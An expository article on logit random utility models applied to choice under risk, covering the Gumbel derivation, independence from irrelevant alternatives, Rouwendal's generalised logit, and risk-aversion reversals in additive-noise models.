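# Logit random utility models and choice under risk: where they fail, and what probability weighting and reference points change

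## What does a logit model assume about choice, and about what the analyst cannot see?

A random utility model is a statistical model of how people choose among a fixed set of options. It assumes that a person attaches a value, or utility, to each option and picks the one with the highest value. The analyst can estimate part of that value from recorded data, such as a price or a travel time, and treats the rest as random. The model therefore predicts a probability for each option rather than a definite choice. The logit model is the most common version. Transport planners use it to forecast how many commuters a new rail line will attract, marketing researchers use it to estimate demand for products, and economists use it to measure how people feel about risk.

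Economists first developed the logit model for options like the bus and the car, and later applied it to gambles, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities (also called lotteries or prospects). Assumptions that do limited harm with buses can lead to perverse predictions with gambles. Some researchers have responded by changing the random part of the model. Others have changed the part that the analyst models, replacing probabilities with decision weights and final wealth with gains and losses. Both groups start from the ordinary logit model for options with sure outcomes.

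### Two roads to work

A commuter might choose between a toll road that takes 25 minutes and costs one dollar and a free road that takes 45 minutes. *Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling* (Koppelman and Bhat, 2006), a training manual for transport planners, gives an example in which each minute of travel lowers an option's value by 0.045 and each cent of cost lowers it by 0.004. With those weights, the toll road has a value of −1.525 and the free road −2.025, so the toll road's value is higher by 0.5.

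If that were all, every commuter with these two roads would take the toll road every morning. But people who look identical in the analyst's data choose differently when they face identical options, and some switch from day to day for no visible reason. Koppelman and Bhat attribute this to several gaps in knowledge. The traveller may be wrong about how long a road takes. The analyst may have no data on things the traveller knows well, such as the odds of finding a parking space. And some mornings have special circumstances, such as visiting relatives or someone needing a lift.

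The analyst handles all of this by splitting the value of each option in two:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the modelled value of option $i$ (−1.525 for the toll road) and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. On this reading, the commuter may know exactly why the free road is better today, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random only to somebody who lacks that information. A psychologist might instead say that the commuter's own valuation varies from one morning to the next. The algebra is the same either way, and choice data of this kind can seldom show which explanation is right.

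### From Gumbel draws to the logit formula

To derive choice probabilities, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the random terms. A logit model assumes that each $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent draw from the same Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme value distribution. This fixes the shape of the distribution and implies that a high draw for one option carries no information about the draw for another. It also implies that the draws have the same spread for every option, person and occasion.

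A Gumbel distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. When its peak sits at zero, the chance that a draw falls below $x$ is

$$F(x) = \exp(-e^{-\mu x})$$

where $\mu$ controls the spread: the variance is $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$, so a larger $\mu$ means draws that bunch more tightly.

Logit models use the Gumbel distribution mostly because it is convenient. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the sum of many small omitted influences, the central limit theorem suggests a normal distribution, which leads to the probit model. But with several options, a probit probability requires numerical integration, while Gumbel errors give a formula that can be computed by hand. Koppelman and Bhat also note that a probit model with independent, equally spread errors gives results very close to the logit. The Gumbel shape is therefore probably the least important of the assumptions, and independence and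 equal spread matter much more.

The formula for two options takes only a few steps. Call the toll road A and the free road B, and let $d = V_A - V_B$. The commuter takes A when $V_A + \varepsilon_A > V_B + \varepsilon_B$, or in other words when $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + d$. Set $\mu = 1$ for now and suppose that $\varepsilon_A$ has come out at some number $x$. The chance that $\varepsilon_B$ lies below $x + d$ is then $\exp(-e^{-(x+d)})$. Averaging over every value that $x$ could take, each weighted by its Gumbel density $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, gives

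$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp(-e^{-(x+d)})\, e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})\, dx$$

The substitution $t = e^{-x}$ turns this into a very easy integral:

$$P(A) = \int_0^{\infty} \exp\left(-t\,(1+e^{-d})\right) dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution function of the logistic distribution. So the difference between two independent Gumbel draws with the same spread follows a logistic distribution, which is where the model's name comes from. Putting $\mu$ back in gives the two-option logit formula:

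$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\mu\,(V_A - V_B)\right)}$$

For the commuter, with a difference of 0.5 and $\mu = 1$, the chance of taking the toll road is 62 per cent.

With more than two options the argument hardly changes. Every rival's draw has to fall below its own threshold, the probabilities of those events multiply, and so their exponents add up inside the integral. The result is the multinomial logit formula:

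$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\mu V_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu V_j)}$$

### Precision, and why only differences count

We call $\mu$ the precision because it determines how closely choices track the modelled values. If the modelled value of one option is 1 higher than that of the other, the logit formula gives the better option a 73 per cent chance of being chosen at precision 1 and a 95 per cent chance at precision 3. At precision 0, each option has a 50 per cent chance. As precision grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1.

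The effect of a change in value also depends on how likely the option already was. Koppelman and Bhat raise the value of driving alone in steps of 1.5 while holding the values of two other travel modes fixed. The chance of driving alone rises from 6 per cent to 21, then 55, 84 and 96. Steps in the middle move more people than steps at either end, because at the ends most people already have a clear favourite.

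Logit choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' values. In another of Koppelman and Bhat's examples, three modes with values −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 have probabilities of 69, 25 and 6 per cent, and adding 1 to every value does not change these probabilities. In the commuter's case, a new parking charge at the workplace would lower the value of both roads equally, so it would not affect the choice of route. A gap of 1 has the same effect whether the two values are 0 and 1 or 100 and 101. Any model in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their values is called an additive-noise model, or a Fechnerian model, after the nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. Logit and the probit with a constant spread are both examples.

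Precision always appears multiplied by a value, so choice data can reveal only their product. Doubling every value and halving the precision leaves every probability unchanged. This will matter a good deal for gambles. Analysts usually set precision to 1 and let the weights absorb it, as Koppelman and Bhat do, so their 0.045 per minute reflects both how much people dislike travel time and how consistently they act on that dislike. Precision cancels in ratios of weights, so 0.045 divided by 0.004 gives a value of 11.25 cents per minute, or 6.75 dollars an hour, at any precision. But if the raw weight on time is half as large in one city as in another, the people there may care half as much about time, they may choose more erratically, or the analyst may have worse data on them.

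### The red bus and the blue bus

Divide one multinomial logit probability by another and the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(k)} = \exp\left(\mu\,(V_i - V_k)\right)$$

In a logit model, the odds of choosing car over bus do not depend on the attributes of a third option, such as a train, or on whether it is available. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. It lets an analyst estimate one model from people who face different sets of options, and forecast the share of a new option by adding one term to the denominator of the choice probabilities.

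The logit formula also makes a famously absurd prediction. Suppose that two-thirds of commuters drive and one-third take a blue bus, and a second company starts running red buses on the same route with the same timetable and stops. We would expect drivers to keep driving and bus passengers to split between the colours, giving shares of two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth. But the formula has to keep the odds of car to blue bus at two to one, and it has to give the two buses equal shares because their values are equal. It therefore predicts shares of one-half, one-quarter and one-quarter, so a quarter of the drivers switch to the bus.

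The problem comes from treating the random terms as independent. Whatever the analyst cannot see about a commuter's feelings towards the blue bus, such as a dislike of standing, applies equally to the red one, so the two random terms should be identical or nearly so. A logit model makes an independent draw for each bus, which gives bus travel two chances of a high draw instead of the one it had when there was only one bus.

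Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a probit model with correlated random terms that they could still estimate on the computers of the time. Thirty years later, de Palma, Ben-Akiva and colleagues (2008), in *Risk, uncertainty and discrete choice models*, still listed the property as the main flaw of the multinomial logit, but added that it arises only when there are more than two alternatives. Many experiments on choice under risk offer people two gambles at a time, so the logit's failures in those experiments must have another cause.

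Logit's assumption that the random terms have equal spread is doubtful even in transport. In *Random Utility-Based Discrete Choice Models for Travel Demand Analysis*, Bhat gives the example of comfort, which varies a lot between trains, because some are crowded, but little between cars. If the analyst has no data on comfort, the random term for the train should have the larger spread. Bhat tested this on a 1989 survey of business travellers between Toronto and Montreal by comparing an ordinary logit with a model that gave car, train and air each its own spread. The second model fitted better, by a margin that would occur in only about one in 4,000 samples if the spreads were equal. The ordinary logit also predicted a larger gain in rail passengers from better rail service than the second model did.

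Bhat also lists an assumption about $V$ rather than $\varepsilon$, that everyone with the same recorded characteristics weighs time and cost in the same way. Some people care much more about saving time than others, and an ordinary logit can only put that difference in the random term. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review in the journal *Marketing Letters*, collects evidence suggesting that the random terms are unlikely to have a constant spread, whether between people or for one person over time, or to be independent of the modelled part of utility. When the options have certain outcomes, these are mostly problems of accuracy, and an analyst can often accept them.

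### Where the model came from

Random terms entered the study of choice through psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone described a person judging which of two stimuli is stronger as comparing two sensations, each of which varies from trial to trial. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the logit formula without random terms, by taking independence from irrelevant alternatives as an axiom about choice probabilities. That property was later seen as a weakness of the model. *Logit*, a textbook chapter by Train (2009), describes three further results. Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximisation. (In the same year Marschak and H. D. Block also studied which patterns of choice probabilities could come from a person who draws a ranking of the options at random.) A. A. J. Marley showed that Gumbel random terms lead to the logit formula, and in 1974 Daniel McFadden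 proved the converse, that the logit formula implies Gumbel random terms.

McFadden also made the model usable. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1974) appeared as a working paper in 1972, while San Francisco was building its BART rail system, and McFadden saw a chance to test the model. McFadden's team surveyed travellers before the trains ran and forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden later conceded in Access Magazine that the team had been partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus. The forecast made the method's reputation, but it is weak evidence for the model's assumptions because two of its components were wrong.

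### Putting a gamble into the formula

For a road or a bus, $V$ is a weighted sum of attributes such as travel time and cost. For a gamble, the analyst needs a rule that combines payoffs and probabilities into one number. The standard rule is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

$$EU = \sum_k p_k\, u(x_k)$$

Suppose a gamble pays 16 dollars or 64 dollars with equal chances, and a person's utility for $x$ dollars is $2\sqrt{x}$. The two payoffs have utilities of 8 and 16, so the expected utility is 12. As de Palma and colleagues stress, probabilities enter expected utility linearly, so a 20 per cent chance of a prize counts exactly twice as much as a 10 per cent chance.

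A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble. Here it is 36 dollars, because $2\sqrt{36} = 12$. The gamble pays 40 dollars on average, so this person would give up 4 dollars of average payoff to avoid the risk. Economists call this willingness risk aversion.

The function $2\sqrt{x}$ belongs to a family with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

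$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r} \quad (r \neq 1), \qquad u(x) = \ln x \quad (r = 1)$$

The parameter $r$ measures risk aversion. At $r = 0$ the person cares only about the average payoff, and the gamble is worth 40 dollars. It is worth 36 dollars at $r = 0.5$, 32 at $r = 1$, and 25.60 at $r = 2$. "Relative" refers to proportions. If both payoffs are multiplied by ten, so is the certainty equivalent, and at $r = 0.5$ a gamble on 160 or 640 dollars is worth 360.

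The other standard family has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

$$u(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-ax}}{a}$$

With $a = 0.02$, the gamble on 16 or 64 dollars is worth 34.45 dollars. Adding 100 dollars to both payoffs raises its value by exactly 100, to 134.45, so the person still gives up 5.55 dollars to avoid the risk. The CRRA person with $r = 0.5$ would value the enlarged gamble at 138.96 dollars, only 1.04 below its average payoff. The two families differ on whether people with more money mind a given risk less, so a researcher who picks one for convenience is still making an assumption about that.

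Some comparisons between gambles don't depend on which family of utility functions we choose. One uses a mean-preserving spread, which makes a gamble riskier without changing its average payoff. For example, equal chances of 0 or 80 dollars are a mean-preserving spread of equal chances of 16 or 64 dollars, since both average 40. Everyone who is risk-averse in the expected-utility sense prefers the less spread-out gamble. For the person with $r = 0.5$, the spread lowers the certainty equivalent from 36 dollars to 20.

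One gamble stochastically dominates another (strictly, in the first-order sense) if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. For example, equal chances of 20 or 64 dollars dominate equal chances of 16 or 64 dollars, because they raise the chance of getting at least 20 dollars from one-half to certainty without lowering the chance of reaching any other amount. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the dominating gamble, whatever their attitude to risk.

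The plain logit model of choice under risk sets $V$ equal to expected utility and leaves the random terms unchanged. Suppose the person with $r = 0.5$ chooses between a gamble that pays 16 or 64 dollars with even odds and a sure 30 dollars. The expected utilities are 12 and 10.95, so the person has a 74 per cent chance of choosing the gamble at precision 1 and a 96 per cent chance at precision 3. The 26 per cent chance of taking the sure 30 dollars at precision 1 comes entirely from $\varepsilon$, because $V$ already includes the gamble's odds.

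## Is the random term in the model the risk that the chooser faces?

The random term is not the coin toss that decides between 16 and 64 dollars. When the person chooses, the coin has not been tossed and they know only its odds, but $\varepsilon$ already has its value and they act on it. Rouwendal (1990) points out in *On Discrete Choice Under Uncertainty* that the random terms are fixed numbers for any one individual, who can therefore weigh uncertain outcomes by expected utility in the usual way.

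The same fact can enter the model through $\varepsilon$ or through $V$, depending on whether the chooser knows it. If a commuter knows that the car park is full today and the analyst does not, the full car park is part of $\varepsilon$. If neither knows, driving is a gamble for the commuter, and the odds of finding a space belong in $V$.

### A noisy chooser is not a cautious one

The size of the error therefore doesn't measure a person's attitude to risk. Suppose an analyst values a gamble at its average payoff times a positive weight, much as the commuter model weighted minutes and cents. A sure 40 dollars, equal chances of 16 or 64, and equal chances of 0 or 80 then have the same value, so a logit model gives any two of them equal shares, whether precision is 0.01 or 100. Lowering precision only moves every choice probability towards one half. This makes a risky option that few people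 wanted more popular, so it doesn't make the modelled person more careful.

With a weight of 0.1 per dollar and a precision of 1, this model gives the gamble on 16 or 64 dollars a 60 per cent share against a sure 36 dollars, although the person with $r = 0.5$ values the two equally. De Palma and colleagues warn that using the average payoff in place of the certainty equivalent is "very likely to be a large misspecification". The same problem arises with roads, since one that takes 15 minutes on some days and 35 on others can have the same average as one that always takes 25. De Palma and colleagues describe a study of drivers in which Lam and Small gave the variability of travel time its own weight in $V$.

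For gambles with stated odds, the usual fix is to use expected utility for $V$, which allows for risk aversion. But the error term still comes from models of choices between buses and cars, where choosing an option means getting it, and it's not obvious that the same term suits a gamble that may or may not pay.

### Applying for a job you may not get

Rouwendal, in *A Note on Discrete Choice Under Uncertainty*, worked out what the error should look like in a simple case. Someone applies for a job without knowing whether the employer will say yes. The application succeeds with a known probability $q$, and otherwise the applicant stays in the present job, which is always available. Rouwendal attaches the random terms to the outcomes. Holding the new job is worth $U_1 = V_1 + \varepsilon_1$ and keeping the present one is worth $U_0 = V_0 + \varepsilon_0$, where $\varepsilon_1$ might include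 a friend who works at the new firm. The expected utility of applying is then

$$q\,U_1 + (1-q)\,U_0 = \left[q V_1 + (1-q) V_0\right] + \left[q\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-q)\,\varepsilon_0\right]$$

The first bracket is the modelled expected utility, as in the patch. The second is the error for applying, which is a mixture of the two outcome errors. If those are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ each, the mixture has variance $(q^2 + (1-q)^2)\,\sigma^2$, which is half of $\sigma^2$ at $q = 0.5$ and 0.82 of it at $q = 0.1$. The mixture also contains the status quo error, $\varepsilon_0$, and its correlation with that error is 0.71 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $q = 0.1$, because an application that nearly always fails is nearly the same as staying put. A logit model needs independent errors with equal variance, and when success is uncertain, the errors for applying and staying put meet neither condition.

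The consequence for choice is easy to derive. Subtract the value of staying from the value of applying:

$$\left[q\,U_1 + (1-q)\,U_0\right] - U_0 = q\,(U_1 - U_0)$$

Since $q$ is positive, the person applies whenever the new job is better than the old one, however small the chance $q$ of getting it. If the new job's modelled value is higher by 2 and the outcome errors are independent Gumbel draws with precision 1, the new job is better for 88 per cent of such people, and they apply at any positive $q$. Logit on expected utility gives a different answer because it multiplies the modelled gap by $q$ but leaves the error at full size.

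| Chance of success | Gap in expected utility | Share applying, errors attached to outcomes | Share applying, logit on expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 88% | 55% |

People do apply less often for jobs they are unlikely to get, but Rouwendal's case assumes that applying is free. If an application instead costs 0.1 units of utility, the person applies only when $q\,(U_1 - U_0)$ exceeds 0.1. The share applying is then 87 per cent at $q = 1$, 73 per cent at $q = 0.1$ and 5 per cent at $q = 0.02$. Logit on expected utility, with the same cost included, gives 48 per cent at $q = 0.02$. It correctly predicts that the share falls with $q$, but its share levels off near one half as $q$ approaches zero, when it should also approach zero.

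### Rouwendal's generalised logit

When people can apply for one of several jobs, expected-utility maximisation implies two conditions. First, the share who stay put must not depend on the chances of success, because anyone who prefers at least one of the jobs to their present one will apply somewhere. Second, if every application has the same chance of success, the share choosing each option must be the same as if success were certain.

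Logit on expected utility violates both. Suppose the present job has value 0 and two new jobs have values 2 and 1. If applications for the new jobs are certain to succeed, 9 per cent of people stay, 67 per cent choose the better job and 24 per cent choose the other. If each application instead succeeds one time in ten, these shares should not change, but logit on expected utility gives 30, 37 and 33 per cent.

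Rouwendal looked for a formula that satisfies the two conditions and is still as easy to use as a logit. To get one, Rouwendal added a weakened form of independence from irrelevant alternatives, which lets the odds between two new jobs depend on their own values, their own chances of success and the value of staying, and on nothing else. Together the conditions imply that

$$P(n) = \left(1 - P(0)\right)\,\frac{g(q_n, V_0)\,e^{V_n}}{\sum_{m \geq 1} g(q_m, V_0)\,e^{V_m}}$$

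where $P(0)$ is the ordinary logit probability of staying. It is as if people first decided whether to look for a job at all, ignoring the odds, and then let the odds affect which job they try for. The conditions don't determine the function $g$. Rouwendal suggests a power of $q$, such as $q$ itself. In the example, suppose that an application for the better job succeeds one time in four and an application for the other always succeeds. The shares become 9 per cent for staying, 37 for the better job and 54 for the other.

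In the 1990 paper, Rouwendal proved that the generalised logit is inconsistent with expected-utility maximisation. Under maximisation, a small rise in the expected utility of job A must affect the share of job B exactly as much as the same rise in B would affect the share of A, and the formula violates this when the chances of success differ. Rouwendal attributes this to the weakened independence condition, the only one that doesn't follow from maximisation. Rouwendal also couldn't find a closed formula by starting from Gumbel errors attached to outcomes, because nobody knows how to solve the resulting integral. A probit model works better, since the analyst only has to adjust its variances and covariances, but in 1990 it was hard to compute with more than about four options.

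Rouwendal fitted a version of the generalised logit to 942 Dutch households that wanted to move from one rented home to another. Rent control had left long queues for some types of home. Households tended to avoid the types that seldom came free, especially if they lived in poor housing. In the Rimcity, the crowded west of the country, the effect almost disappeared, perhaps because people there took waiting for granted. Households that want scarce homes stay in the queue longer and so turn up more often in a survey, and Rouwendal could correct for this only roughly. The estimates are decent evidence that the odds influence which homes people look for, but they don't help much in judging whether the formula is right. Rouwendal and de Palma (1996) later returned to this regulated market, and to the question of how uncertain availability should enter a choice model, in *Availability constraints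 in the Housing Market*.

### What happens when all the odds shrink

The job example is one case of a general result. Take any two gambles, multiply every winning probability by a factor $s$ below 1, and let the remaining probability pay nothing. Both expected utilities shrink by the factor $s$ (if we set the utility of nothing to zero), and so does the difference between them. In an additive-noise model the choice probability was a function $G$ of the difference $d$, and it is now

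$$P(A) = G(s\,d)$$

which lies closer to one half. For a logit model this has the same effect as multiplying the precision by $s$. The person with $r = 0.5$ takes the gamble on 16 or 64 dollars over a sure 30 dollars 74 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that each option comes with only a one-in-ten chance of being played at all. The figure drops to 53 per cent, although nothing has changed in what the person would receive if the chance came up.

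This problem does not depend on the Gumbel distribution. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, give an example with uniform noise between −1 and 1. A sure 10 dollars has utility 8 and a 90 per cent chance of 30 dollars has expected utility 10.8. The gap of 2.8 is larger than any difference the noise can produce, so nobody takes the 10 dollars. When both winning probabilities are cut to a quarter of their original values, the gap falls to 0.7 and 21 per cent of choices go to the 10-dollar prize. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that the problem extends to every rule in which the choice probability depends only on the two expected utilities. No such rule leaves all choice probabilities unchanged when both options are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer proposed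 this invariance in 2006 as the counterpart of expected utility for random choice.

A further result explains why. An expected-utility maximiser must value a coin toss between gambles A and B at exactly the average of their values. If each gamble, including the coin toss, gets its own independent random draw, the valuations will violate this condition with probability one, so the person is not maximising expected utility at that moment. If the random terms attach to the payoffs instead, as they do when people's tastes are random, $s$ multiplies the errors along with the utilities and cancels out.

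Whether the scaling is a flaw depends on what $\varepsilon$ represents. If it represents carelessness, the scaling is quite plausible, because people may pay less attention when little is at stake and so answer less carefully when faced with one-in-ten chances. If it represents reasons that the analyst cannot see, the scaling is unjustified, because those reasons weaken at the same rate as the visible ones. The issue matters a good deal for the experimental case against expected utility, much of which rests on pairs of gambles scaled down in this way.

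### Choosing the worse of two gambles

Additive noise also makes a logit model predict choices that hardly anyone would defend. A 1 per cent chance of 11 dollars stochastically dominates a 1 per cent chance of 10 dollars. With linear utility and precision 1, their expected utilities are 0.11 and 0.10, and the model predicts that people pick the 10-dollar gamble 49.8 per cent of the time. When both amounts are certain, it predicts that people choose 10 dollars over 11 dollars 27 per cent of the time.

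Raising the precision does not help much. At precision 100 the model still predicts that 27 per cent of choices go to the 10-dollar gamble, but when two ordinary gambles differ by ten cents in average payoff, it predicts that only about one choice in 22,000 goes to the one with the lower average. People's choices between such ordinary gambles vary more than that, so a single precision fitted to both kinds of pair will predict at least one of them badly.

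An additive-noise model built on expected utility can't avoid dominance violations unless it stops being random. For the person with $r = 0.5$, a sure 30 dollars has the same expected utility as a 68.5 per cent chance of 64 dollars, and the gamble on 16 or 64 has the same expected utility as a 75 per cent chance of 64 dollars. Choice probabilities depend only on the difference in expected utility, so the model predicts that 26 per cent of the time this person takes a 68.5 per cent chance of 64 dollars over a 75 per cent chance of the same prize, exactly as often as the person takes the sure 30 over the gamble. We can translate any pair of gambles in this way, so the error rate can be zero in the translated pairs only if it is zero everywhere.

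Ryan (2020) studied pairs like the translated ones, which differ only in the chance of winning the better of two prizes. Ryan showed that some additive-noise model fits if the probability of choosing the better gamble depends only on the gap between the two chances, and if choices also satisfy a strong form of consistency and a technical assumption. People who never choose a dominated gamble satisfy the first condition too. So respect for dominance is compatible with much of what additive-noise models assume, and the conflict comes from combining a smooth error with expected utility.

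Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, had participants answer each problem twice and found some dominance violations, but fewer than the additive-noise model predicted. De Palma and colleagues report a smaller test with 72 students at the University of Virginia. Forty of them preferred a sure 3 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of about 4 dollars. When the safe option was improved to an even chance of 3 dollars or 3.20, six of the forty switched to the gamble. That is 15 per cent, whereas a little under 44 per cent should have switched if all the students had been alike and had drawn fresh errors each time. The students surely differed in their tastes, which would also keep switching low, so this test is only suggestive and Loomes and Sugden's result is stronger evidence.

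### Gambles that resemble each other

The 10-dollar and 11-dollar gambles are nearly identical, so much of what an analyst cannot see about one applies to the other, but a logit model draws their errors independently. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, tested this independence directly with 138 participants at the University of East Anglia. They used a safer bet (a 90 or 65 per cent chance of 10 pounds) and a riskier one (a 25 per cent chance of 40 pounds). Participants chose between each bet and a series of sure amounts from 4 to 10 pounds, and between each bet and a series of long shots with a 10 to 25 per cent chance of 60 pounds.

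As the alternative improves, fewer people choose the bet, and their number falls more gradually when the comparison is noisier. Both bets faced the same alternatives, so a more gradual fall for one bet means more noise in comparisons with that bet. If each gamble had its own independent error, the same bet should be noisier in both series. Instead, the riskier bet was noisier against sure amounts and the safer bet was noisier against long shots. Noise seems to depend on how much the two options have in common. Butler and colleagues rejected the version of additive noise in which every gamble can have its own spread, so the logit model, which requires equal spreads, fails as well.

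When people choose among more than two gambles, independence from irrelevant alternatives creates the red bus/blue bus problem, in which adding a near-copy of one option takes too much share from the others. Suppose the person with $r = 0.5$ can take the sure 30 dollars, the gamble on 16 or 64, or a third gamble that pays 16 or 64.01 on the same toss of the same coin. The extra cent should make no difference to anyone who wanted the sure money. But in a logit model at precision 1, adding the third gamble cuts the share taking the sure 30 dollars from 26 to 15 per cent, and with ten such gambles it would be 3 per cent.

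Gambles with different prizes can still share errors if they pay out in the same events. Suppose that half of all households would buy flood insurance from the only company that sells it. A second insurer then offers an equally attractive policy. The analyst doesn't know how badly a given household would need cash after a flood, but that need raises or lowers the value of both policies together. A logit model gives each policy its own independent error, so it predicts that two-thirds of households will now be insured.

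The standard remedy for the bus problem comes from McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, which relaxed the independence assumption by grouping similar options and applying a logit model to the groups. This would work for the two flood policies, but it is harder to apply to gambles because how alike two gambles are depends on their odds. In Rouwendal's setting, if applications for two quite different jobs each succeed one time in ten, their errors have a correlation of 0.99, since both applications will probably leave the applicant in the present job. If each succeeds nine times in ten, the correlation is 0.01. Any fixed grouping of jobs would therefore be wrong in one of these cases. Rouwendal also showed that the mathematics behind McFadden's family of models fails once success is uncertain.

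## Why can a logit model predict that a more risk-averse person takes more risk?

Economists fit logit models to choices between gambles mainly to measure risk aversion. They estimate $r$ for two groups and conclude that the group with the higher $r$ is more cautious. That conclusion makes sense only if the model predicts that people with a higher $r$ choose the riskier of two gambles less often. A logit model built on expected utility often predicts the opposite, which we call a risk-aversion reversal.

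### A long shot against five dollars

Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give the example of a choice between a sure 5 dollars and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar with probability 0.9. The gamble pays 6.90 dollars on average, so a person who cares only about the average payoff prefers it. With CRRA utility, anyone whose $r$ is above about 0.19 prefers the 5 dollars.

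To see what a logit model does with this pair, it helps to split the gap in expected utility into two parts. Compared with taking the 5 dollars, the gambler has one chance in ten of moving up to 60 and nine chances in ten of moving down to 1:

$$EU(\text{gamble}) - EU(\text{sure } 5) = 0.1\,[u(60) - u(5)] - 0.9\,[u(5) - u(1)]$$

The table shows both parts, together with the gamble's certainty equivalent and the chance of taking it at precision 1.

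| Risk aversion $r$ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Upside, $0.1\,[u(60)-u(5)]$ | Downside, $0.9\,[u(5)-u(1)]$ | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 5.50 | 3.60 | 87% |
| 0.19 | $4.96 | 2.95 | 2.98 | 49% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 1.10 | 2.22 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 0.52 | 1.78 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 23% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 33% |
| 3 | $1.05 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 39% |
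| 5 | $1.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 44% |

In the CRRA formula, an extra dollar adds about $m^{-r}$ to the utility of someone who is getting $m$ dollars. Raising $r$ therefore shrinks the utility of every dollar above the first, and shrinks that of higher dollars by a larger proportion. Up to $r = 0.75$, the gamble's upside falls faster than its downside, so the model predicts, as it should, that a more risk-averse person is less likely to take the gamble. Above that, there is little upside left to lose but the downside keeps shrinking, so the difference in expected utility between the gamble and the safer option closes towards zero. A logit model turns a small difference into a probability near one half, so the predicted chance of taking the gamble rises again.

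This near-indifference doesn't reflect the person's preferences. Someone with $r = 3$ values the gamble at 1.05 dollars, yet the model predicts that they choose it over 5 dollars 39 per cent of the time. Someone with $r = 0.5$ values it at 2.80 dollars, but the model predicts that they choose it only 25 per cent of the time. CARA utility produces the same pattern. The chance of taking the gamble falls to a minimum of 11 per cent when $a$ is about 0.11, then rises as $a$ increases further.

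### Which models keep people in the right order?

Apesteguia and Ballester show that the problem is general. They consider pairs of gambles for which, if one person prefers the safer gamble, everyone more risk-averse prefers it too. Examples are a gamble and a sure amount, or a gamble and its mean-preserving spread. They call a model monotone for such a pair if the probability of choosing the riskier gamble falls as risk aversion rises.

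In an additive-noise model, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble depends only on its expected utility minus the safer gamble's, and it rises with this gap. So the probability falls with $r$ exactly when the gap does. Expected utility theory doesn't guarantee that the gap falls with $r$. It requires people above a certain $r$ to prefer the safer gamble, which determines the gap's sign, but it doesn't restrict how the gap's size varies with $r$.

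CRRA and CARA utility both fail the condition that the utility gap, meaning the expected utility of the riskier gamble minus that of the safer one, always falls as risk aversion rises. Suppose that all payoffs are at least 1. CRRA utilities then lie between $-1/(r-1)$ and 0 for $r$ above 1, and CARA utilities lie between 0 and $1/a$ for positive $a$. Both ranges shrink to zero as risk aversion grows, so the gap between any two gambles does too. Now take an ordered pair in which neither gamble dominates the other. At some level of risk aversion, people prefer the safer gamble, so the gap is negative, say −0.5. Because the gap approaches zero as risk aversion grows further, it must rise somewhere, and the probability of choosing the riskier gamble rises with it.

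The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, so replacing the logit with a probit would not help. Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that every such pair has a turning point in risk aversion, beyond which the predicted probability of choosing the riskier gamble only rises. The same problem arises with discount rates, because a very impatient person in these models gives all future payments a utility close to zero. The problem matters less there in practice. In the payment schedules that Steffen Andersen and colleagues offered Danish adults in a 2008 study, the lowest turning point is a discount rate of 425 per cent a year.

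### Two answers and a ceiling

If a group takes the long shot over the 5 dollars 33 per cent of the time, a logit model with precision 1 can match that rate with an $r$ of either 0.32 or 2. A person with an $r$ of 0.32 values the gamble at 3.89 dollars, and a person with an $r$ of 2 values it at 1.11. An analyst who has data only on this pair cannot tell which $r$ is right.

If the group never takes the gamble, the model cannot match its behaviour, because the predicted probability of gambling never drops below 22 per cent. The best-fitting value is 0.75, where that probability is lowest. Somebody who would give up the gamble for a sure 1.20 dollars therefore gets the same estimate as somebody who would give it up only for 2 dollars or more. Apesteguia and Ballester describe this turning point as an upper bound on the risk aversion that maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, can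 find. That is right for people who almost always play safe. For those in between, like the 33 per cent group, there is a second answer above the bound, where the model predicts that more risk-averse people gamble more often.

Raising the precision deepens the dip but doesn't move the turning point, because precision multiplies the whole utility gap by a constant. At precision 3 the lowest probability is 2 per cent instead of 22, still at $r = 0.75$. An analyst who estimates precision along with $r$ can therefore fit very cautious behaviour, but partly by concluding that these people are unusually consistent.

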